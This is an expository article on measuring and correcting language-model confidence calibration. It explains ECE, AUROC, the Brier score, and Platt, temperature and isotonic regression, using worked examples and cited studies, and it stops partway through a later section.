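# Calibrating language-model confidence by fine-tuning and by regression

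## Confidence scores and how they are measured

A confidence score is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a language model's answer is correct. People use these scores to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a human reviewer or a stronger model. This works only if the scores match the model's actual accuracy, so that about nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. With language models the share is often lower, partly because of the training that follows pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text).

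Two common methods improve the calibration of a model's confidence scores. Post-hoc regression uses graded answers to fit a function that maps each raw score to a corrected one, leaving the model unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further so that it produces better scores itself.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, so who can do it depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. A closed-weight model runs on its provider's machines, and outsiders can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that as a service. A regression doesn't require access to the weights because it uses only confidence scores and grades.

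Developers rarely publish calibration figures, so users who want to know whether a model's confidence scores need correcting usually have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration.

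### Where a score can come from

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each factor is the probability the model gave to one token, given the question and the tokens before it. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its *T*-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. When the model must choose from a fixed list of labels, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the permitted labels. On every model and task the paper tested,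 this ratio ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the raw product did.

This gives the probability of a particular string of words, which differs from the probability that the answer is true. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so each gets a low score although both are correct. The score also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open-weight models on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, and the ranking of the answers also changed. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that in mathematical reasoning, the probabilities of individual tokens can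 be saturated and poorly calibrated, and that patterns across the full solution give a more reliable signal.

A second source of confidence scores is to show the model a question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of "Yes" as the next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a True/False version called P(True). Xie and colleagues divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so probabilities of 0.72 and 0.08 give a score of 0.9. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones on tasks from trivia to programming, though their models tended to give their own answers scores that were too high. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the same question before asking about one answer improved the scores.

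Verbalized confidence is simpler. It is a number, such as "80%", that the model writes when prompted for one. These numbers tend to cluster on a few values, which causes some trouble for the measures below. *Rescaling confidence*, a 2026 paper on the choice of scale, found that most reports on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100.

Agreement among repeated samples measures confidence without asking the model to report it. The user asks the model the same question many times, sampling with some randomness, and the score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives twenty samples as a typical number, so the score takes about twenty times as much computation as a single answer. The score can be high for a wrong answer, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample.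 *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with verbalized confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 and 0.19), but verbalized confidence left the fewest errors when the least confident answers were dropped. Fifty questions are too few to show which measure is best, and none was reliable enough to use alone.

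The last source is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an output) to predict whether the answer is correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) fitted one to a model that forecasts world events. Forecasts that the model gave a written probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 came true 44% of the time. The average gap between score and hit rate was 0.093 for the written probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes outperformed verbalized confidence in all three domains it covered. Some of that advantage may come from fitting the probe to graded answers, a step that prompting for a confidence score doesn't include.

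These sources differ in how much access to the model they require. Verbalized confidence and agreement need only the text of the replies. A probe needs the activations, which in practice means having the weights. Token probabilities and P(True) require more than the text but less than the weights, because some services return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) along with the text. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) computed P(True) from the twenty log-probabilities it requested for the reply. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is therefore stricter than necessary in classing methods based on token probabilities as requiring access to a model's internals. A user whose provider withholds log-probabilities can use only the methods that work from text.

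### Calibration and discrimination

A good score has two properties, and it can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

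Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Measuring calibration and discrimination requires only a score and a grade for each answer.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five of its answers a confidence of 0.95, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.85, and two of those are correct. Overall, six of the ten answers are correct.

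The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With bins 0.1 wide, the two groups land in separate bins. The group at 0.95 confidence has an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.15, and the group at 0.85 has an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.45. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30.

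The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all five answers at 0.85 in the example were correct, they would be underconfident by 0.15, the other five would be overconfident by 0.15, and the ECE would be 0.15. With bins 0.2 wide, all ten answers would share one bin with an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.90, so the errors would cancel and the ECE would be zero. The effect is smaller in real data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the ECE of one set of published scores under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156, although the published scores were worse than two recalibrated versions under every rule. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, *Rescaling confidence* found relative differences of up to about 13% between ten bins and twenty, because so many scores shared the same few high values. Guo and colleagues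 use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues and Xie and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For confidence scores, it is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain this interpretation using pairs of abnormal and normal scans, which radiologists rate from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

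In the example there are six correct and four incorrect answers, which makes 24 pairs:

- In 12 pairs the correct answer has 0.95 and the incorrect one 0.85, for 12 points.
- In 10 pairs both have the same score (four pairs at 0.95 and six at 0.85), for 5 points.
- In 2 pairs the correct answer has 0.85 and the incorrect one 0.95, for nothing.

The AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Ten of the 24 pairs are ties, and ties will be common whenever a model writes only a few different numbers.

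AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 0.2 from all ten would leave it at 17/24 but change the ECE a great deal. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than a measure of calibration. That seems too general, because someone who can check only the fifth of a model's answers with the lowest scores needs a good ranking and has little need for the scores themselves to be accurate.

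The five open-weight models that Xie and colleagues tested show that confidence scores can rank answers fairly well and still be poorly calibrated. Averaged over seven tasks, the models' AUROC ranged from 0.749 to 0.810 and their ECE from 0.111 to 0.256. The worst ECE on a single task was 0.411, for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a set of trivia questions, 53% of which it answered correctly.

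### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. In the example, the four correct answers at 0.95 contribute 0.0025 each and the incorrect one contributes 0.9025. The two correct answers at 0.85 contribute 0.0225 each and the three incorrect ones contribute 0.7225 each. The sum is 3.125, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.3125.

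Brier (1950) devised the score for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those of the formula above. Under many grading schemes at the time, forecasters could improve their marks by announcing something other than what they expected, and Brier wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to. Statisticians now call such a scheme a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and as strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The paper treats scores as rewards to maximise, while most later work treats them as losses to minimise, which only changes the sign.

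A line of algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. If an answer is correct with probability *p* and the model reports *q*, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on the reported confidence *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome can fail to have its smallest expected value at *q* = *p*, though it seems just as reasonable a measure. With *p* = 0.6, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.2*q*, which is smallest at *q* = 1, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to report certainty about answers that are right six times in ten.

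The Brier score also needs no bins, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose it to compare verbalized confidence in fifteen commercial models. On four-option questions, guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103. Five models scored worse than this baseline, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367.

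### The same score for every answer

If all ten confidence scores in the example were 0.6, the overall accuracy, every answer would fall into one bin. Confidence and accuracy would both be 0.6 in that bin, so the ECE would drop to zero. Every pair would be a tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5. The Brier score would be (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24.

| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
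| Raw (0.95 and 0.85) | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.3125 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE but does not help a user decide which answers to check, so a low ECE alone does not make a score useful. Brier argued similarly that a close match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful weather forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives a probability near 0 or 1.

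The Brier score improved too, which may look odd for a proper scoring rule, since the raw scores were at least higher for the more accurate group. The Brier score of the raw scores is 0.24 + 0.1125 − 0.04. The 0.24 is what the constant score gets. The 0.1125 is a penalty for miscalibration, equal to the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the two groups. The 0.04 is a credit for separating the answers into groups with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4. Giving every answer 0.6 removes both the penalty and the credit, and the Brier score improved because the penalty was larger. The Brier score can therefore fall even when the scores lose all discrimination, so it makes sense to look at AUROC as well.

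A score can do well on all three measures and still be unable to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. One of their artificial scores was the chance of success on the question, so it was the same for all ten answers, whether right or wrong. It achieved an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83 by separating easy questions from hard ones.

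## Fitting a regression to a ticket classifier's confidence

Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression are the three common kinds of post-hoc regression, and all are older than today's language models.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

John Platt published his method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose output can be any number and is not a probability. It sends that output, *z*, through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters:

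$$q = \sigma(az + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The formula takes the log-odds of a confidence score *p*, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5 and about 2.2 for a score of 0.9. The slope *a* spreads the scores out or squeezes them together, and the intercept *b* moves all of them up or down. Fitting means choosing the *a* and *b* that give the lowest log loss on the graded answers. If *q* is the adjusted score, each correct answer adds −ln *q* to the log loss and each incorrect one adds −ln(1 − *q*), so confident mistakes add the most. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule.

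Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted such curves to the P(True) scores of five open-weight models on three sets of mathematical word problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, they got *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.48 on GSM8K, where the model is right 82% of the time. On GSMHard, where it is right 35% of the time, they got *a* = 0.57 and *b* = −1.74. When these curves are applied to log-odds, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.38 on GSMHard. The slopes (*a*) are nearly equal, so almost all of the difference comes from the intercepts (*b*).

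Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in 2017, borrowing a device already familiar from statistical mechanics. It applies when a model chooses among *K* options. The model computes a number called a logit for each option and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before the conversion, and the confidence score is the probability of the top option:

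$$q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities toward 1/*K*, and one below 1 pushes the top probability toward 1. The option with the largest logit remains the most probable, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. As with Platt scaling, one picks the *T* with the lowest log loss. Ma and colleagues fitted temperatures to the tokens of the final answer and got values between 1.67 and 4.48, all above 1, as one would expect for overconfident models.

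With only two options, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *a* = 1/*T* and *b* fixed at 0. For this reason, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) considers it usually unnecessary to fit only the temperature. Without the intercept *b*, temperature scaling can move a two-option score toward 0.5 but never past it, so no temperature could correct a group of answers that score 0.9 and are right 35% of the time.

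### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected score never falls as the raw score rises. Among all functions that meet this condition, it fits the one with the smallest squared error on the graded answers, and the result is a step function. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied the method to classifier scores in 2002.

Pooling adjacent violators is a short procedure that finds the staircase. It sorts the answers by raw score and starts with their outcomes as values, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average and treats them as a single block from then on. It repeats this until the values never fall.

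Take five answers with scores from 0.5 to 0.9:

| Raw score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The only violation is between confidences 0.6 and 0.7, where the outcome falls from 1 (correct) to 0 (incorrect). Averaging the two gives 0.5 for both. The sequence is then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never decreases, so the procedure stops after one step.

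The fit gives the answers at 0.6 and 0.7 the same score. It also assigns certainty to every new answer that scores 0.9, which is far too confident given that the evidence is two correct answers. Both effects recur in real data. The ECE on the five answers is zero, as it is for any isotonic fit on its own data, because each block's value is the average outcome in the block. Testing whether the fit worked therefore requires answers that were not used to make it.

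Confidence values of exactly 0 or 1 can make some measures infinite. Log loss, for example, is infinite for a wrong answer with a confidence of 1. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for models that may decline to answer, and its penalty for a wrong answer also grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. Anyone who uses such a measure after an isotonic fit has to cap the corrected scores slightly below 1.

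The ten-answer example from the previous section is easier because it has only two raw scores. Isotonic regression maps 0.95 to 0.8 and 0.85 to 0.4, the accuracies of the two groups. Platt scaling finds the same two values, with *a* of about 1.48 and *b* of about −2.97. The ECE drops from 0.30 to zero, and the Brier score from 0.3125 to 0.20. Giving every answer 0.6 would result in a worse Brier score, 0.24, because it wouldn't separate the two groups. The AUROC stays at 17/24 because the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

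### Stated confidence on support tickets

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) used isotonic regression to calibrate the confidence of language models classifying IT tickets. The dataset contains 47,837 employee requests to an IT help desk, each in one of eight categories such as hardware, access or HR support. Four fairly small models classified the tickets: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The prompt listed the categories and asked for a label and a confidence from 0 to 1. Gupta ran each model once with no examples in the prompt and once with 24, three per category. Gupta then fitted a separate isotonic regression for each of these eight conditions on 500 tickets and tested it on 1,000 others.

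Gupta chose isotonic regression because a confidence that a model writes out is not a logit, so Platt and temperature scaling do not apply directly. One could convert the stated numbers to log-odds, but a stated confidence of 1 has infinite log-odds, and in one of the eight conditions every ticket got a 1.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE after fit | Raw AUROC | AUROC after fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
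| Claude Haiku 4.5, examples | 0.477 | 0.386 | 0.035 | 0.664 | 0.659 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples | 0.459 | 0.541 | 0.021 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, examples | 0.447 | 0.524 | 0.049 | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| Llama-3-8B, no examples | 0.378 | 0.428 | 0.025 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.376 | 0.456 | 0.030 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.047 | 0.671 | 0.678 |
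| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | 0.355 | 0.468 | 0.032 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Llama-3-8B, examples | 0.255 | 0.594 | 0.014 | 0.601 | 0.601 |

All eight conditions were badly overconfident, with a raw ECE between 0.332 and 0.594. Fitting the regression reduced the ECE by at least 86% in every condition, to between 0.014 and 0.049. The AUROC changed by at most 0.007, and in six conditions it was the same to three decimal places.

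The second row is the extreme case. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 but classified only 45.9% of them correctly, so its ECE was the difference, 0.541. When all the raw scores are the same, isotonic regression can only return the average outcome in the calibration data, which was 0.480 across 500 tickets. Every test ticket therefore got 0.480, and the remaining ECE of 0.021 is the gap between that score and the accuracy on the test tickets. The AUROC was 0.5 before and after, as it is for any constant score.

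Without examples in the prompt, the same model had a lower accuracy of 0.376 but an AUROC of 0.655. Adding examples improved the labels but made the confidence scores useless for ranking. Someone who checked only accuracy and the ECE after the fit would have preferred the prompt with examples and missed the problem with ranking.

The correction is still useful even when the score is constant. Gupta assumes, for illustration, that a correctly routed ticket costs nothing, a ticket that a person sorts costs 1, and a wrongly routed ticket costs 5. Automatic routing is then worthwhile only if the label has at least an 80% chance of being right. A help desk that trusted GPT-4o-mini's confidence of 1.000 would route all 1,000 test tickets automatically and get 541 of them wrong, at an average cost of 2.7 per ticket. With the corrected confidence of 0.480, it would send every ticket to a person,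 at a cost of 1 per ticket. But it could not pick out the 459 tickets that the model had classified correctly.

After correction, seven of the eight conditions had no ticket above the 80% line. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, had 19, all correct, which lowered the average cost from 1 to 0.981. Gupta got some ranking information from scoring each of GPT-4o-mini's labels by the share of the eight conditions that gave the same label. This raised the AUROC for the prompt with examples from 0.500 to 0.593.

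### Stated confidence on seven sets of questions

The ticket study covers one dataset on which its models did poorly. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, applied isotonic regression to the verbalized confidence of three open-weight models (Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b). They used seven sets of questions, including some that the models almost always answer correctly.

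Yang and colleagues' scores mean something different from those in the ticket study. They showed the model only the question, asked how likely it was to answer correctly, and compared the stated probability with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. The target is therefore the model's expected success on a question rather than the correctness of one sampled answer, and the Brier score measures the squared distance from a fraction instead of from 0 or 1. Their error figures can't be compared directly with Gupta's, but the comparison before and after the fit is still informative.

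The fit lowered the Brier score in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and question set, and the ECE in 19. The rank correlation between stated confidence and actual success, which does the job of AUROC when the target is a fraction, changed by at most 0.042. These four combinations cover most of what happened:

| Model and questions | Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 0.120 → 0.081 | 0.169 → 0.024 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
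| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 0.467 → 0.027 | 0.549 → 0.021 | 0.02 → 0.04 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, AIME | 0.213 → 0.154 | 0.291 → 0.160 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH | 0.019 → 0.022 | 0.005 → 0.026 | 0.36 → 0.36 |

The first row is the best case for a regression. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence tended to be higher for questions it answered correctly, but it was too high overall. The regression corrected the overconfidence without changing the ranking.

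The second row shows by far the largest improvement, but it is the least meaningful one. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and Qwen3-8B's average success on them was 3.1%. Giving every question a confidence of 0.031 would have produced a Brier score of 0.030 or lower, so the fitted score of 0.027 is hardly better than a constant's. GPT-4o-mini's result on the tickets is similar. A large fall in the Brier score or the ECE mostly reflects how far the average raw score was from the actual success rate.

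In the last row, the fit made calibration slightly worse. On MATH, a set of competition problems, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence already had an ECE of 0.005, which left almost nothing to correct. The fit mainly added its own error, even though it used 12,000 questions. Similarly, only one of the methods Guo and colleagues tried improved the ECE of a Reuters news classifier that was already below 0.01. It makes sense to measure the calibration of the raw scores first and leave them alone if it is already good.

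### When the ranking changes

Wu and colleagues describe isotonic regression as correcting the size of confidence scores while preserving their ranking, which is nearly right. A strictly increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged, but not every fitted function is strictly increasing.

Isotonic regression creates ties, which can change the AUROC. In the five-answer example, the raw scores have an AUROC of 5/6, because the correct answer at 0.6 ranks below the incorrect one at 0.7. Pooling ties that pair, which raises the AUROC to 5.5/6. On new answers, ties can raise or lower it. In Gupta's study, the AUROC of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.664 to 0.659 with examples in the prompt and rose from 0.671 to 0.678 without them. Gupta also reports the average error rate among the remaining answers as one drops the least confident ones, and this rose for both prompts. A user who needs a full ranking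 can sort by the raw scores and use the corrected ones as probabilities.

Platt scaling can reverse the order of the scores, because it does not require a positive slope. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, one of the easier sets of word problems, Ma and colleagues got *a* = −0.30 and *b* = 6.02, so a higher P(True) gave a lower corrected score. A reversal turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, and 0.4 into 0.6. The ECE still fell by 45%, to 0.032, because the large intercept keeps most corrected scores near the model's accuracy of 94%. The reversal does not show up in the ECE alone, so the sign of the slope is worth checking. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order, and when higher scores go with lower accuracy, it merges them into one block.

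Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question but can change the order of answers to different questions. The new confidence depends on the logits of all the options, and these can differ greatly between two answers with similar confidence. Suppose a model answers a two-option question with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. On an eight-option question, it gives its choice 0.65 and each of the other seven options 0.05, so its confidence is higher on the second question. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence becomes 0.55 and the second 0.34, because the higher temperature adds a little probability to each of seven alternatives instead of one.

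*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* gives an example of this dependence on the number of options. The tutorial runs Laya, a model that picks from a list of options the user supplies, on 1,065 synthetic questions. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Fitting a separate temperature for each group lowered the groups' average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073.

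### How many graded answers a fit needs

Grading answers takes most of the time in a regression, since the fitting itself takes a fraction of a second. The number of graded answers needed depends on how flexible the function is. In the Laya tutorial, temperature scaling came close to its best result with 10 graded items per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 to do comparably well, and isotonic regression about 80. With 320 items per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error. These figures come from a single small dataset that a language model wrote and labelled, so they are a better guide to which methods need more graded items than to exactly how many to grade.

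Ma and colleagues found that 50 graded answers substantially reduced the ECE on all three of their problem sets. Fewer were enough on GSMHard than on the two easier sets, because wrong answers provide the evidence of overconfidence. Among 50 random answers from Llama-3.1-8B, about 32 would be wrong on GSMHard and about 9 on GSM8K. A model that is right 95% of the time would give two or three wrong answers in 50. Ma and colleagues suggest including more wrong answers in the fitting set. Anyone who does this has to weight the answers to restore the true proportions of right and wrong ones, or the fitted scores will be too low.

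With enough labels, the choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression makes only a small difference. On the P(True) scores of Ma and colleagues, Platt scaling had the lower ECE in eight of fifteen combinations of model and problem set, isotonic regression had the lower ECE in six, and the two tied in one. In the paper on code revision, replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

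Temperature scaling has a more mixed record. It did best in the image-classification tests of Guo and colleagues, where it reduced one network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.050. But it did worse than isotonic regression in all fifteen combinations when Ma and colleagues applied it to the average probability of the answer tokens, and it was generally ineffective in the code-revision paper. Platt scaling therefore looks like the safer choice for language models when labels are few.

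There is also a theoretical result on isotonic regression. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, proved that its ECE on new answers shrinks toward zero as the number *n* of graded answers grows, at a rate of at least about

$$n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}.$$

The proof assumes that each outcome is either 0 or 1 and that the graded and new answers are independent draws from the same source. It assumes nothing about how the raw scores relate to accuracy.

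The argument depends on how many steps the staircase can have. Each step's height is the share of correct answers in a block, so a block of two answers can only have a height of 0, 1/2 or 1, and a block of three adds only two new heights, 1/3 and 2/3. A staircase with many different heights therefore needs large blocks. Rossellini and colleagues show that *n* answers allow at most about 0.88 × *n*^(2/3) heights, which is fewer than 60 for Gupta's 500 tickets. Because the number of blocks grows more slowly than the number of answers, the average block gets larger, and its share of correct answers becomes a better estimate of the true probability.

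Platt scaling has no such guarantee. It maps each distinct raw score to a different corrected score, so it doesn't produce groups of answers whose accuracy one could estimate. Without further assumptions, the true accuracy could be different at every score. In practice, Platt scaling does well because real calibration curves are often close to its S-shape.

The theorem is not useful for deciding how many answers to grade. At a rate of *n*^(−1/6), halving the bound takes roughly 64 times as many labels. With the constants in the proof and a 95% guarantee, the bound for 500 labels is above 1, the largest possible ECE. Gupta's fits on 500 tickets had errors below 0.05. Rossellini and colleagues think the bound is loose, and they cite earlier work that reached the faster rate of *n*^(−1/3) by assuming that accuracy does not fluctuate too much as the raw score changes. At that rate, halving the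 error takes eight times as many labels.

Whether the graded answers come from the same source as the new ones matters more than exactly how many there are. Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic regression to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on GSMHard and applied it to the same model's answers on GSM8K. The ECE rose by 0.189, because the regression had been fitted to problems that the model usually gets wrong and so lowered the scores too much. Transfer in the opposite direction reduced the ECE by 0.209. Applying a regression fitted to Qwen3-4B-Instruct to Llama's GSM8K answers raised the ECE by 0.458. A few dozen graded answers from the model and task at hand are therefore likely to be more useful than thousands from another model or task.

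## What a regression on the score alone cannot recover

A regression on the score alone gives the same corrected score to any two answers with the same raw score, even when other information about them shows that one is much more likely to be right. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of the answers are correct. In the other 20%, the model always confuses minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, so a regression has nothing to correct. Yet anyone who noticed which questions involve converting minutes and hours could predict every mistake.

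### Three parts of the squared error

As before, let *y* be the outcome and *q* the corrected score. Let *a* be the share of correct answers among those with the same raw score, and *m* the probability that an answer is correct given everything one can observe about it, such as its topic or the model's activations. The error of a single score then splits into three steps:

$$y - q = (y - m) + (m - a) + (a - q)$$

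Squaring this and averaging over all answers leaves only the three squares. The cross terms vanish because *y* averages to *m* among answers with the same observable features, and *m* averages to *a* among answers with the same raw score. So

$$E[(y-q)^2] = \underbrace{E[(y-m)^2]}_{\text{outcome noise}} + \underbrace{E[(m-a)^2]}_{\text{hidden information}} + \underbrace{E[(a-q)^2]}_{\text{mapping error}}$$

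Outcome noise is the error that remains even when a prediction uses every available input. Hidden information is how much the chance of being right varies among answers with the same score. Mapping error is the gap between the corrected score, *q*, and the accuracy of answers with that raw score. A regression on the score chooses only *q*, so it can reduce the mapping error but not the other two terms.

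Suppose the model in the example had reported 0.9 for every answer. The squared error would be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. Correcting the score to 0.8 lowers the error to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The difference of 0.01 is the mapping error, (0.9 − 0.8)². If the observable features include the type of question, *m* is 0 for the conversion questions and 1 for the others, so there is no outcome noise, and the remaining 0.16 is all hidden information.

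In the ten-answer example from the earlier sections, the isotonic fit left a Brier score of 0.20. All of that comes from outcome noise and hidden information, but we can't tell from the scores and grades alone how much comes from each.

In *Novel decompositions of proper scoring rules for classification* (2015), Meelis Kull and Peter Flach called the hidden part "grouping loss". In *Beyond calibration* (2022), Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux showed how to estimate it from graded data by splitting cases with the same score by some other feature and comparing the groups' accuracies. If answers scored 0.7 split into two equal groups that are right 60% and 80% of the time, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. A finer split might reveal more, so the method gives a lower bound. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (2026), Melo, Varoquaux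 and Le Morvan found substantial grouping loss when language models answer questions, though less in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

Isotonic regression can add a further loss because it cannot reverse the order of the scores. Suppose equal numbers of answers have raw scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and graders who allow partial credit mark them 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. The best non-decreasing map sends the three scores to 0, 0.75 and 0.75, with an average squared error of (0 + 0.0625 + 0.0625)/3, or 1/24. A map that could reverse the order would have no error. Checking the calibration of the fitted scores would not reveal this loss, because the answers with a fitted score of 0.75 have an average grade of 0.75.

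### A richer predictor on BoolQ and ARC

Dey and colleagues tested how much better a predictor performs when it has other inputs besides the score. They ran Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, and 1,172 from ARC Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The raw score was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all permitted options.

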